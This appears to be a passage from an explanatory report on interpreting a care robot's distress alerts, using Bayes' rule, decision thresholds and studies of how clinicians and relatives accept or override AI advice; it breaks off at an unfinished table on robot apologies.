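Suppose the wife is at work when the robot alerts her that her husband is distressed. She can accept the alert and go home, check it by ringing him, or override it and carry on with her day. Her choice should depend on how likely the alert is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How often a flag is right

In the example, the robot assesses the husband at intervals and either flags distress or reports none. It flags 80% of the moments when he is distressed (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the other moments unflagged (its specificity). He is distressed in 10% of all moments (the base rate). Over 1,000 moments, the results would look like this.

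| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot flags distress | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Robot reports no distress | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flags (37%) are right. Calm moments outnumber distressed ones by nine to one, so even a modest error rate on calm moments produces more false flags than true ones. Overall, the robot is right in 845 of the 1,000 moments, whereas a robot that never flagged anything would be right in 900.

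Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

chance of distress after a flag = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With these figures, that is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, divided by 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.215, or 37%.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the flag, the odds of distress are 1 to 9. The robot is 0.80 / 0.15, or 5.3, times as likely to flag a distressed moment as a calm one, so a flag multiplies the odds by 5.3. The new odds are 5.3 to 9, which is again a probability of 37%.

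If the same robot monitors a second man, who is distressed in 40% of moments, it raises 320 true flags and 90 false ones in 1,000 moments, so a flag is right 78% of the time. But it reports "no distress" in the other 590 moments and is wrong in 80 of them, about one in seven, compared with one in 39 for the first man.

A robot that earned a good reputation on a hospital ward, where many patients are distressed, could therefore raise mostly false alarms in a contented household. The base rate of distress can also change within one household. In the weeks after a bereavement, the wife should take the robot's flags more seriously and be less reassured when there are none.

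### What "I'm fine" adds

The wife rings home, and her husband tells her he is fine. Suppose he says this 30% of the time when he is distressed, out of habit or to spare her, and 95% of the time when he is not. He would then say "I'm fine" after 24 of the 80 true flags and about 128 of the 135 false ones. The chance that he is distressed is now 24 out of 152, or 16%. His answer multiplies the odds of distress by 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32.

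If he gives any other answer, the chance rises to 89%, because 56 of the true flags remain and only about seven of the false ones. The call is worth making because either answer moves her estimate far from 37%.

The flag is still evidence of distress after he has reassured her. Without a robot, the chance that he was distressed after saying "I'm fine" would be only 3%, and the flag raises it to nearly five times that. She can reasonably believe him, stay at work and ask again in the evening.

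### When the robot works from the same words

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that, given how the husband really feels, his answer is unrelated to whether the robot would flag him. That may be roughly true if the robot measures his heart rate, but it is false if the robot works from his words, as the Tufts prototype does.

A second robot could have the same sensitivity and specificity but rely mainly on his words. It would flag every moment when he does not say he is fine, which includes 70 distressed moments and 45 others. When he does say he is fine, it would flag 10 distressed moments and 90 others. The totals would still be 80 distressed moments and 135 others, but combining the robot's report with his words would be less informative.

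| What the wife knows | Robot independent of his words | Robot that relies on his words |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 37% | 37% |
| Flag and "I'm fine" | 16% | 10% |
| Flag and any other answer | 89% | 61% |
| Any other answer, without a robot | 61% | 61% |

When he complains, the second robot's flag adds no information, because his complaint caused it. A wife who multiplied the odds as if the flag were separate evidence would be 89% sure when she should be 61% sure. She could not detect the mistake from the accuracy figures on the box, because they are the same for both robots. She would have to know what input the robot uses.

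Counting shared evidence twice is called correlation neglect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person and a machine that each have a set of clues, some of them shared. If the two are equally capable and the person already has half of the machine's clues, an ideal decision-maker gives each side's evidence two-thirds of its full weight. Someone who overlooks the overlap gives both sides full weight. In the model, once more than half of the machine's clues are shared, a more capable machine can make such a person less accurate, because it supplies more evidence to count twice. Some distrust of the machine can then accidentally improve the person's accuracy.

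How often people make this mistake is less clear. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and estimated that people gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data provided little evidence on whether they also overlooked the overlap.

### How sure she needs to be

To decide whether to treat a patient, a doctor needs more than a probability. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that the doctor must also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of treating, which are often hard to put into numbers.

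Let B be the benefit of acting when the husband really is distressed, and C the cost of acting when he isn't. If p is the chance that he is distressed, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, that means acting when p is above

C / (C + B)

The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent form 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is harm.

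Asking the husband how he feels does little harm if he is content. With C = 1 and B = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Changing his treatment is riskier, because a drug he doesn't need can have side effects. With C = 10 and B = 20, the threshold is 33%.

| At a base rate of 10% | Chance of distress | Ask him? (threshold 5%) | Change treatment? (threshold 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 2.5% | No need | No |
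| Flag only | 37% | Yes | Ask first |
| Flag and "I'm fine" | 16% | Again, later | No |
| Flag and any other answer | 89% | Ask what is wrong | Worth considering |

Without the robot's report, the chance of distress would be 10%, which is already enough to justify a question. On these figures, the robot helps the wife most by showing her when she doesn't need to ask. For the man who is distressed 40% of the time, a report of "no distress" still leaves a 14% chance that he is distressed, so his family should ask him regardless of the report.

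Although a flag with no other evidence gives 37% in the table, which is above the 33% threshold, the formula does not justify changing the treatment without speaking to the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe it as a rule for cases where no further diagnostic information is available, and here a telephone call would supply some. For cases where more tests are possible, Pauker and Kassirer's paper uses two thresholds. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without more tests above the upper one, and tests in between.

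Using the invented figures, if a doctor changed treatment after all 215 flags, the total benefit would be 80 × 20 − 135 × 10 = 250 units. If the doctor asked the husband first, and changed treatment unless he said he was fine, the total would be about 56 × 20 − 7 × 10 = 1,050 units. However, 24 distressed moments would go untreated, at least until someone asked again.

The margin is also too thin to rely on. If the robot's specificity were 80% instead of 85%, a flag would be right only 31% of the time. If the husband were distressed in 8% of moments instead of 10%, a flag would be right 32% of the time. Either change would put the flag below the threshold, and no family will know these figures to within a few points.

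Estimates of the harms and benefits are even rougher, but only their ratio matters. The wife can ask herself how many needless calls she would make to catch one bad afternoon. If the answer is twenty, her threshold is about 5%. Doctors already make such judgements by intuition, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

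The ratio should also reflect what the patient minds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula that represents how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment. If the husband dislikes needless medication twice as much as his doctor assumed, C rises to 20 and the threshold to 50%, and the flag alone does not raise the probability that high. Repeated questions can also become a burden. By the tenth "Are you all right?" of the day, C might be 5, and the wife should wait for a 20% chance before asking again.

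### Grounds for setting a report aside

Overriding a report means returning to what one believed before it, not believing the opposite. If the wife discards "no distress" because the television drowned out her husband's voice, the chance that he is distressed goes back up from 2.5% to 10%.

A clear answer from the husband himself is the best reason to override the report. He also has a claim to the last word on his feelings, whatever the odds that the robot is right. His answer is weaker evidence if he often says he is fine when he is distressed. If he does so in 80% of his distressed moments instead of 30%, the chance that he is distressed when the robot flags distress and he says "I'm fine" is 33%, hardly lower than after the flag alone. "My back aches, but I loved seeing them" is better evidence than a reflex "fine", because a man who wants to end the conversation is less likely to say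 it.

The wife knows things about the day that the robot doesn't, and they change the base rate for distress. If the grandchildren have just left after a happy visit, she might put the chance of distress at 3% before any flag, and a flag would raise it only to 14%. If her husband buried his brother that morning, she might start at 50%, and the same flag would raise it to 84%. Context can also explain the signal behind the flag, such as a raised heart rate. But the explanation should be something she already knew, not an excuse she found because she disliked the report.

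A robot's sensitivity and specificity may not hold for a patient unlike the people its makers tested. Suppose they tested it on people with mobile faces, and its specificity falls to 60% for a man whose face is masked. At a base rate of 10%, only 18% of its flags for him would be correct.

Poor input can spoil a reading, for example when someone else in the room is talking, the microphone is at the wrong end of the table, or the patient's speech has grown faint as a dose of medication wears off. At worst, the robot is as likely to flag a calm moment as a distressed one, which makes its report useless.

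Moving the husband into a nursing home would be hard to undo, so C is very large. That is a reason not to act on the report, but it doesn't make the report less likely to be true. With C = 180 and B = 20, the threshold is 90%, and even a flag followed by a complaint (89%) would not reach it. The decision needs a proper assessment by someone who has talked to him.

### When her own impression should give way

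The wife should also not override the robot just because her husband looks gloomy, since facial masking can make him look that way even when he is not distressed. If his face looks gloomy to her in 90% of his distressed moments and 80% of the others, seeing it multiplies the odds of distress by only 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1. If the robot has reported no distress, the chance that he is distressed rises from 2.5% to 2.9%, so she should let the report stand. If she is still worried, she should ask him, because looking harder at his face won't help.

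She has less reason to defer to the robot if it also relies on his face, because nobody has yet shown that robots read masked faces better than relatives do. Until someone does, it is safest for her to distrust any reading of his face, including her own.

A professional's impression can also be biased. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in the courts, describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges who received sentencing advice from an algorithm. A convict's age, marital status, employment and race helped to predict when a judge would depart from the advice. Black convicts tended to receive longer sentences, which suggests that some departures came from prejudice. A nurse who overrides "no distress" because a patient seems cold and sullen may likewise be reacting to the patient's masked face rather than to what the patient feels.

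### Patients who cannot answer

For a patient who cannot report his own feelings, the most informative check is missing. Nurses have long faced this problem with pain, which is not the same as distress but is similarly private. Herr, Anderson and colleagues, in *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self‐Report*, state that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists, and recommend that staff work through a hierarchy of methods. *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* gives the order:

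1. Try to get the patient's own report.
2. Look for possible causes of pain.
3. Observe the patient's behaviour.
4. Ask someone who knows the patient.
5. Try a painkiller and see what changes.

A robot that reads faces or voices observes behaviour, so it belongs at the third step. When it raises a flag, the nurse should return to the first two steps, asking any question the patient might be able to answer and checking for possible causes, such as a full bladder or a twisted sheet.

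**Locked-in patients** can think clearly but can barely move, so the priority is to find them a way to answer. *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable* (Waydhas, Ull and colleagues, 2024) studied a related group of 75 intensive-care patients who were awake on ventilators but could not communicate adequately by gesture, lip-reading or writing. An experienced doctor scored each patient's pain from 3 (no pain) to 12, based on facial expression, arm movements and tolerance of the ventilator. The patients then rated their own pain with an eye-tracking device.

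The doctor's scores averaged 3.25, which is close to no pain on the scale used. The patients' own ratings averaged almost 4 out of 10, and the two sets of scores had no significant correlation. The patients' answers on two separate pain scales had a correlation of 0.78, so they were probably not choosing numbers at random. The patients were all at rest and in one hospital, and the doctor's scale might work better during a painful procedure. Still, a robot that read the same signs would probably have reported that most of these patients were comfortable.

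If the patient can answer by eye tracking, the robot should relay the patient's own answers. *Assessing Pain Research* notes that a patient with no means of communicating may have no way to agree with an assessment or rebut it. Staff should treat every report about such a patient as unconfirmed, however long the robot has been in use.

People with **advanced dementia** often find questions about their feelings hard to answer, but some may still be able to. *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* suggests simple words or categories for people who cannot use a number scale. If those fail, it recommends established observation scales. Observing the same person repeatedly also helps, it adds, although no single behaviour is specific to pain.

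PainChek, a phone app, already does part of what a mediating robot would do for these patients. *Pain in people with dementia* describes how the app uses artificial intelligence to look for nine facial movements associated with pain, while a staff member completes a checklist of 33 other signs. Nursing homes in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom used the app for more than two million assessments of 89,230 residents between 2018 and 2023.

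PainChek's wide use does not show that it is accurate. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* found good reliability and validity in patients with dementia. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) had two raters assess 103 American nursing-home residents, one using PainChek and the other an older observation scale. The raters agreed in 92.7% of cases at the "no pain" level but only 69.1% at the "mild" level. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek's maker. More importantly, both tools infer pain from behaviour, so even when the raters agreed, they could both have missed a resident who was in pain but lying still.

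People who know the patient also make mistakes. *The Rotterdam Elderly Pain Observation Scale (REPOS) is reliable and valid* warns that proxy assessments often underestimate pain. *Validation of Doloplus-2 among nonverbal nursing home patients* found the same risk with proxy assessments, and a risk of overestimating pain with its observation scale. Nurses' estimates also seemed to depend on whether they knew the patient was taking pain medication. The study recommends using both methods and, if in doubt, erring towards overestimation. That makes sense for a mild painkiller, when C is small compared with B, but not for a sedative that could make a frail person fall.

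**Infants** differ from both groups because they have never been able to describe their feelings, so no one has an earlier record of the robot's accuracy with them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* says that nurses can use behaviour scales consistently, but finds too little evidence that the scales can distinguish pain from fear or other distress. If a robot reports that a baby is in pain, a parent can more safely take the report to mean only that something is wrong, then try feeding, changing and holding the baby.

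Remedies of this kind also serve as weak tests. Suppose a patient settles after a painkiller 80% of the time if he was in pain and 50% of the time if he wasn't, because restlessness often passes by itself. Seeing him settle would raise the chance that he had been in pain from 37% to only 49%. Staff would need to see the pattern several times before relying on it, and they should use a remedy they would be content to have given even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

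### Does it help to let a person decide?

Hospitals could avoid these calculations by having a human always decide, but clinicians would gain little from the software if they accepted its results only when they already agreed with them. In interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, several cardiologists and patients wanted clinicians to check the software's results and overrule them when necessary. Some cardiologists also said they would rely on the system if it confirmed what they thought.

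*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It argues that each override carries information about the patient, because the clinician chose differently based on something they knew. That may be true, but the override rate alone cannot show whether the overrides were wise. At a base rate of 10%, 63% of the invented robot's flags are wrong, so a nurse who dismissed most of them could be doing her job well or badly, depending on which ones she dismissed.

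The value of human checking depends on whether people reject the robot's wrong reports. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of these, a human made the final decision. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

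The average combines gains and losses, depending on which partner was more accurate. When the human was more accurate, the combination outperformed either partner alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds more accurately than the AI (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. People were much worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

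Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, with small human audits. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory.

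In the invented example, taking the husband at his word would be right in 925 of 1,000 moments, compared with 845 for the robot. His wife would be right in about 949 if she concluded that he was distressed only when the robot flagged him and he did not say he was fine. If she let the robot overrule him, she would be right in only 845. She could therefore be more accurate than the robot if she asks him, but less accurate if she goes by his face.

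Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear, nose and throat doctors diagnose 100 images, then diagnose them again three months later with help from software that got 95 of them right. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 cases. They accepted the software's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases where they overrode it, they were right 31.7% of the time.

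Doctors may reject advice mostly on hard images, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The 104 rejections produced 33 correct diagnoses, and the software must have been right in at least 55 of the other 71. Overriding it therefore lost more correct diagnoses than it gained. The professors, who rejected the advice most often, scored 89.7%, below the software alone. However, the researchers used only images on which two specialists fully agreed. This excluded the ambiguous cases, where a doctor's judgement might have helped most.

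*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* also found that experience did not protect examiners from mistakes. Examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the software agreed with it.

Judges who set bail differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that lets everyone override does not distinguish between these two groups.

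Records from ordinary hospital work are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots flagged by the AI software in the first year with it, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that its flags were usually right or stopped checking them.

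Follow-up scans do not settle whether radiologists were right to override the software. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not find, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of the new scans. The first diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have cleared the clot. Fewer than 4% of patients came back for a second scan, and they were probably not typical. A family will find it even harder to judge whether they were right to override a robot's report of emotion, because they have no scan to check.

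Two recent studies had better results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who checked legal requirements with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted reviewers, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working alone answered just over a third of quiz questions correctly, while teams of people and AIs reached 81.7%, compared with about 75% for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses, so people seem to have helped mainly by choosing well between AI answers. A wife with one robot has no second machine to compare it with, but she can check its report with her husband.

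*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) is the closest study to emotion reports. People and AI separately took a standard test that involves choosing one of four words to describe the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 90% and people averaged 71%. But when the researchers combined many people's independent answers by vote, the groups beat GPT-4o's combined answers, and mixed groups of people and AI did best. The photographs did not show patients with masked faces, and a family cannot gather answers from that many people. However, people in the study answered without seeing the AI's answer first, and that practice might carry over to health care.

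Even good feedback may not correct someone who has seen the machine's answer first. In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have learned from the treatment results that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. A wife who rings home after every alert could have the same difficulty if she explains away each "I'm fine".

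## Which designs and rules keep reliance in line with accuracy?

The physicians who struggled to learn from their patients' results had seen the AI's classification first. A robot's makers can change what the wife sees, and when, to make a wrong report easier to notice. Researchers have tried several such changes on clinicians and online volunteers. The tasks ranged from assessing lung disease to estimating the carbohydrates in a meal, so the results only suggest how relatives might respond to an emotion report.

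### Stating how sure the robot is

A robot could attach a probability to each report, such as "He is content, 70% sure." The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often such reports are right. Out of ten reports marked 70%, about seven should be right. The robots in this table each make ten reports and get seven right.

| Robot | Stated confidence | Right | What the wife learns |
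|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, one level | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | How many mistakes to expect, but not where |
| Calibrated, two levels | 80% on five, 60% on five | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 | Which reports to check first |
| Overconfident | 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | To check too little |

Ten reports are too few to show whether a real robot is calibrated. A robot whose 70% confidence is accurate would still get five or fewer of them right about 15% of the time, but it would very rarely get only 50 right out of 100.

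A robot can also be calibrated on average but misleading about the patients who most need it. Suppose it gives 100 reports a confidence of 80%, and 80 are right. If 90 of them are about people with mobile faces and 75 of those are right, only five of the ten about people with masked faces are right. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites a similar problem that can persist for under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small.

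Stated confidence can improve reliance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw an AI's confidence became better at following its correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones. A randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a related idea on 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

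The traffic light showed an average from three language models of different families rather than ChatGPT's confidence in itself. A home robot could similarly have separate programs judge the same recording, but programs trained on the same mistaken labels would tend to make the same mistakes. The trial tested the general and case-specific cues together, so it cannot show which one helped.

People do not always act on an AI's stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, it only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) draws on prospect theory, which holds that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Its software calibrated a probability, then adjusted the displayed figure to offset this tendency, and people made better decisions. This would be awkward in a care robot, because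 if the wife repeated the adjusted figure to a doctor, the doctor would take it for the robot's actual estimate.

The number can also change how sure people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's. The wife might have good reason to be unsure but lose that doubt because the robot displayed 90%. Something similar may happen without a number. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision aid suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when the aid was on, though the difference was just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy.

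### Staying silent when unsure

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. When the AI was uncertain, its recommendations made them do worse. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI should read the cases it is confident about, leave the rest to clinicians, and offer help only when the clinicians are unsure.

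Engineers call withholding doubtful outputs selective prediction, or abstention. They usually assume that a person who gets no prediction will decide as if the software did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. They treated three cases alone, then six with software. For about half the clinicians, the software withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

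| For conditions the software tended to get wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Before they started, the clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood that a deferral meant the software might or might not have predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a deferral to mean the condition was absent. The predictions shown for other conditions may also have distracted the clinicians.

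The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. After collecting the data, the researchers also found a fault in how cases were selected for the survey, which is another reason to repeat the study. On the other hand, they used the confirmed diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A working system has to guess which of its predictions are wrong, and *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that models rarely abstain when abstaining matters clinically.

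A wife who checks her phone at work and finds no report may take that as good news. The robot could instead display "No reading since 2 pm. Ask him." But the clinicians also received an explicit message, so a manufacturer would need to test whether relatives who see such a notice do ask. Prior experience with decision software might help. Missed treatments rose by two percentage points among clinicians who had used it before and by 13 among those who had not. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience may not explain the difference.

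### Giving reasons, or just his words

Much of the doubt about explanations goes back to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). One of its tasks resembles the work of the Tufts prototype, because people decided whether the feeling in a written beer review was mostly positive or negative. Each version of the experiment had about 100 online participants, who judged 50 reviews.

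| Who judged the beer reviews | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| The software alone | 84% |
| People who saw the software's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw its most influential words highlighted | 88% |

The highlights made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the software was unsure. People accepted its uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

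Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy reached 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, well below the 76% the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. The explanation did not improve their accuracy further, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. In the medication video, a longer explanation mainly changed whom people blamed for the disagreement.

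The content of an explanation matters, though. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. It also describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped when they showed where and why the AI might fail. So "I heard only two short sentences, with the television on" would probably help the wife more than "He sighed four times," because it gives her a reason to check.

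A robot could also relay the husband's words without drawing a conclusion: "I'm worn out, but it was lovely having them here." Bansal's unaided readers were almost as accurate as the software, which suggests that a family might lose little accuracy by interpreting the words themselves. However, the researchers had chosen unambiguous reviews, and the husband's remarks may be harder to interpret. If he says very little, the robot may have nothing useful to relay.

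A robot can also slant its report by choosing which of a patient's words to pass on. If it picks the six gloomiest sentences from a cheerful day, it implies that he was unhappy. It could avoid this by relaying his full answer to the same question each evening. A sound clip would let his wife hear whether he said "lovely" or "lonely". But a recording reveals more about him than a one-word summary does, so he should be able to listen to it first and delete it.

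### Asking the husband before telling anyone

Another design would let the husband correct a reading before it reaches his wife. Suppose the invented robot, with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, privately asks him how he is after each flag and alerts his wife unless he says he is fine. As before, he says so in 30% of his distressed moments and 95% of his other moments.

| Over 1,000 moments, 100 of them distressed | Alert sent at once | Alert sent unless he says he is fine |
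|---|---|---|
| Alerts his wife receives | 215 | 63 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 37% | 89% |
| Distressed moments she hears about | 80 | 56 |
| Chance of distress when she hears nothing | 2.5% | 4.7% |

The wife receives far fewer false alarms, but she no longer hears about 24 distressed moments that the robot detected. When she rang home herself after a flag and her husband said "I'm fine", she still had a reason to ask again in the evening, whereas now she never learns of the flag. Her husband gains control over what she knows, which seems a fair exchange when he is only in an ordinary low mood. For a danger such as suicidal thoughts, the couple could agree in advance on what the robot may send without asking him first.

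The wording of the robot's question could affect the patient's answer. "You seem low. Shall I tell your wife?" encourages him to agree, and he can over-rely on the robot's reading of his mood just as his wife can. It would be safer for the robot to ask "How are you feeling?" and show him the reading only after he has answered. The robot should ask on a private screen or through an earpiece. If he refuses to share his mood, it should send nothing, because even a notice that he declined would be a report about his emotions.

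The older adults who watched the Georgia Tech videos wanted the robot to cue the caregiver subtly. A cue that the husband has approved could do that without implying a judgment of him, but this approach doesn't work for a patient who cannot answer.

### Making up one's mind first

Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of doing this in a study of 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

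Some people saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence level. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The researchers called the last three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| Design | Right over all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
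|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but made no real difference to overall accuracy. People also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more. A manufacturer that chose its design by customer ratings might therefore pick one that leaves people more vulnerable to the AI's errors. On average, forcing people to think helped most among those who enjoy mental effort, and a carer may have little energy for it at the end of a long day.

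Recording an answer before seeing AI feedback did not prevent over-reliance in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray interpretation. After participants saw the feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

A trial published in 2026 found no overall advantage in having physicians give their own opinion before seeing an AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed for discussing diagnoses. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due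 to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. That is plausible because the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians did with its help, and holding on to a first opinion does more harm when the other opinion is usually better.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's answers moved towards the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time otherwise. A robot in the kitchen could be influenced in the same way. If it hears the wife say "You look miserable" and then reports that her husband is low, it may only be repeating her impression.

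The wife should ask her husband how he is and write down his answer before she looks at the robot's report. If she writes down how his face looks instead, she will often start from a misreading, and she may become attached to it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting recommendation fell by 42% with each extra point of initial confidence. If someone hesitant would switch half the time, someone one point more confident would switch about 37% of the time.

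### Practising on the robot's mistakes

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice, make their own assessment first, and pause when the software conflicts with what they find at the bedside. This advice is sensible, but it does not come from a trial. General training and warnings did not prevent over-reliance among the Pakistani doctors or the cat owners.

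Practice with immediate correction may work better. *Learning to Trust* (2026) assigned people to an AI whose confidence was informative, too high, too low or reversed. The reversed AI was more likely to be right when it seemed less sure. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. Jabbour and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can learn from experience how much to trust an AI.

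The wife could practise this with her husband during the first two weeks by guessing whether each report was right, then asking him. A supplier's stock examples would teach her less, because they might not include his long pauses or the way his voice fades before a dose. Too many planted errors could teach her to reject every report. A trial of such training should therefore count both the correct reports that people reject and the wrong ones they accept.

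### When the robot apologises

After a robot makes a mistake, designers can try to repair trust by having it apologise. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues reported an experiment on this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (December 2025), with 30 university students and a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched bricks for a model wall, and in a separate task it reported how many bricks remained in a store. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. The students rated their trust out of 100, and their average rating before they met the robot was 65.3.

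| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause |
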